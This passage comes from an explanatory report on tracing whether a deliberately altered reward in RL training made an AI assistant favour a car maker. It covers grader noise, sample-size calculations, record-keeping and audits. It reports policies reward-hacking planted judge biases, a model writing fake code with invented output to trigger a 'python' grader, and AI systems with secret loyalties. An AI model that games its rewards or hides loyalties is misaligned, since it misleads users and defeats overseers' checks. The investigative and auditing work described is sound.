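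The same rollouts with the same rewards had different effects on different models, but the later checkpoint also started with higher accuracy, 13.5 percent compared with 2.5 percent. Converting the average accuracies to odds removes most of the interaction. The later checkpoint's answers multiplied the odds by about 2.2 for the earlier model and 2.4 for the later one. Results also varied widely between runs, and one run in the group that gained 4.5 points on average finished at 80 percent.

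### A reward swap on grade-school mathematics

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, changed only the reward between training runs. Each run trained a 1-billion-parameter language model with GRPO for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One grader checked the answers exactly, another did the same but reversed a random 10 percent of its verdicts, and another checked only whether the response had the required format. The exact grader then scored every trained model on 1,319 test problems.

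| Grader used in training | Test accuracy | Share of the exact grader's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.3% | |
| Exact | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% |
| Format only | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% |

Rows with two figures show two seeds. Hou ran the exact grader only once here, so the percentages of its gain are rough, but this imprecision is far too small to explain the gap between the noisy grader and the format-only grader.

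Using the training grader to measure progress was an early mistake in the study, because it made the format-only runs appear almost perfect at every step. A test for favoritism should measure the preference with the same matched pairs in every run, without using the suspected reward.

The random reversals did little harm because the average reward still favored correct answers. A correct answer earned a point 90 percent of the time and a wrong one 10 percent of the time, a difference of 0.8, compared with 1 under the exact grader. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't cancel this shrinkage exactly, although Hou argues that it does. If half the answers in a large group are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 with or without the reversals, so a correct answer's average advantage still falls from 1 to 0.8. But the optimizer, Adam, rescales updates by their recent size, which can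 make up for uniformly smaller gradients.

The remaining noise tends to average out over thousands of rollouts, but a steady bonus for naming Norvik does not. Random reversals are also as likely to affect a Halden answer as a Norvik answer of the same quality, so they don't consistently train the policy to prefer either.

Systematic grading errors can accumulate because the policy can learn what triggers them. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, moderate random errors delayed learning but didn't change the final accuracy much. When the grader accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at a lower level. When it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model began to write imitation code with made-up output. The damage depended on how often the starting policy produced the trigger and whether responses containing it tended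 to be correct.

Random error can do harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders in *Checking the Checkers* and found that random errors mostly slow learning. But in one of those studies, reversing 10 percent of individual scores lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and in another, a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent of questions had reversed rewards. In Hou's runs with 30 percent reversals, models kept only 61 and 83 percent of the gain on a separate set of problems.

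Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers still disagree about why the models differ. So reinforcement learning can strengthen an existing habit in some models even when the reward contains no information. A few runs with random rewards would show whether Norvik's share rises without a reward that favors it.

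### How many runs it takes

Runs that differ only in their random seed can give different results, as the scores for individual rollouts did in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*. To compare two sets of runs, the number needed in each is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between identical runs, Δ is the true difference to detect, and 1.96 and 0.84 have the same roles as in the calculation for matched pairs. Suppose Norvik's share varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 30 points (σ = 0.3), and the investigator wants to detect a difference of 35 points (Δ = 0.35). The formula gives 2 · 7.84 · 0.09/0.1225 = 11.5, so the investigator needs about 12 runs with each reward, or 24 in all. (A t-test needs 13 with each reward, because it accounts for estimating σ from the same few runs.) Asking each trained model more questions doesn't reduce this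 number much, because it measures that model more precisely but gives no information about how the next run would turn out.

The two-by-two experiment needs more runs. Its interaction combines four averages, so the standard error is 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of runs of each kind. Detecting an interaction of 56 percentage points when σ is 30 points takes nine runs of each kind, or 36 altogether.

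The spread varies a great deal with what researchers measure. Three runs in *MLToolBench* (2026) finished within 2 points of one another on task success, with a standard deviation of 1.0. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, larger than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe that it tested. At that spread, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 13 runs per reward. In *Why2Speak* (2026), one measure of a model's behavior was +0.110 with one seed and −0.070 with another under the same reward. It makes sense to repeat the original training a few times before changing anything, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends, and to use the spread of those runs for σ.

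Using the same seeds for both rewards may reduce the number of runs. If M seeds each produce one run per reward, and the paired results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/M

*FlowCred* (2026) proves a general version of this for video models. With ρ = 0.5, the 12 runs per reward become about six pairs, or eight after the t-test's correction. The correlation may be much lower in practice, since two policies start writing different text as soon as their rewards push them in different directions. Only some of Zhang's seed-matched pairs started from identical rollouts. Having very few pairs also limits how strong the evidence can be. With five, the exact test Zhang used cannot give a p-value below 0.031, even if every pair favors the same side.

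Shorter runs use less compute, and their results may vary less, but the preference also has less time to grow. The number of runs needed depends on the ratio of σ to Δ. If runs a quarter as long have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a difference of 0.15, seven per reward are enough, and those seven use less compute than two full-length runs. However, a short run can end before the preference appears. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to an AI judge in eight settings. The policy learned to exploit it in six of them, starting between step 68 and step 478. A 300-step test would have missed three of those six.

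If the two rewards produce similar results, the investigator should report how large a difference the runs could have missed. Zhang decided before training that a loss of less than 1.5 points would count as small, then showed that the loss was below that limit. Deciding in advance also stops an investigator from trying several measures of favoritism and keeping the one that gives the expected answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a comparison of four training methods in which the best method depended on the metric.

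### The records an investigator needs

A developer can run these tests only if it has kept the right records:

- The full text of rollouts, including prompts, tool calls and the training step. Without the text, nobody can rescore them or look for the favored name.
- Every term of the reward as a separate number, along with its weight.
- Exact versions of the rubrics, reward models, judge models and their prompts, and search tools. If a judge's name now refers to a newer model, rescoring with it tests the wrong judge.
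- A history of changes to all of these, showing who made each change, who approved it, when, and for what stated reason.
- Checkpoints from before, during and after the stage, with the optimizer's state, the random seeds and the training settings.
- The SFT and preference data, with the annotator or model that produced each item.

Logging each reward term separately makes it much easier to tell when a problem began. Wang and colleagues logged the judge's ordinary score and the added bias separately, so they could see when the policy began to earn the bonus. They then gave AI agents only the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores. The best agent noticed the problem in all six runs, and its estimates of when the problem began fell outside the reference ranges by only 11 steps in total. Simpler monitors that judged the responses one step at a time missed the problem in three of the six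 runs. Access to the full text can therefore make up for a good deal of missing detail about the reward, at least when there is only one planted bias to find.

### What an outside auditor can establish

An auditor who has access only to the finished model can use matched pairs to show that it favors Norvik and how strongly. Testing successive releases can show when the preference first reached users, but not what caused it, because releases usually differ in their training data, rewards and system prompts. An auditor who can also query the grader can run swap tests to show that the grader is biased, but not that its bias influenced what the policy learned. To confirm the cause, the auditor needs checkpoints and the means to train from them, or a developer willing to run the tests while the auditor watches.

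In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January.

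A company can promise to hire an auditor without promising access to reward logs. An auditor of internal controls could confirm that the company records every change to its graders without rescoring any rollouts. Auditors have asked for clearer rules, though they have a commercial interest in them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the head of an audit firm, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules that bind auditors. To investigate favoritism, an auditor would need the agreement to cover stored rollouts, separate reward terms and the history of changes, and to provide compute for reruns.

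### Cause, change and intent

A rerun can establish that the reward caused the preference, but not that anyone changed the reward. The reward model may have been biased from the start, perhaps inheriting the bias from its base model.

Suppose the change history shows that an employee added the criterion "recommends an established manufacturer" to the persona rubric on 3 March. If retraining with the new rubric produces the preference for Norvik and retraining with the old one doesn't, the investigator knows which change was responsible and who made it.

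Retraining can't show whether the employee meant to help Norvik, because the same criterion produces the same preference whatever its author wanted. Evidence of intent has to come from what people wrote and did. A message asking for more Norvik recommendations would be direct evidence. It would also be suspicious if the employee had tested the new rubric only on questions about Norvik, avoided the usual review, or restored the criterion after a colleague deleted it. If the employee was instead trying to stop the assistant from recommending fraudulent sellers, there should be complaints about such sellers from before 3 March, and the criterion should also help other established carmakers.

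*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists an AI company executive as a possible principal, and such a person might be able to edit the change history. Investigators should therefore get copies of it from systems the suspects don't control. For Grok 4, outsiders have no records that would establish a cause, a change or an intent.

Someone can also tamper with the reward deliberately and fail to change the model's behavior. In two of Wang and colleagues' eight settings, the policy never learned to exploit the planted bias, and a real saboteur could fail in the same way. If the model favored Norvik anyway because of its SFT data, an investigator who found both the tampering and the preference might wrongly conclude that the tampering caused the preference. Rerunning the stage without the tampering would show that the preference still appears.
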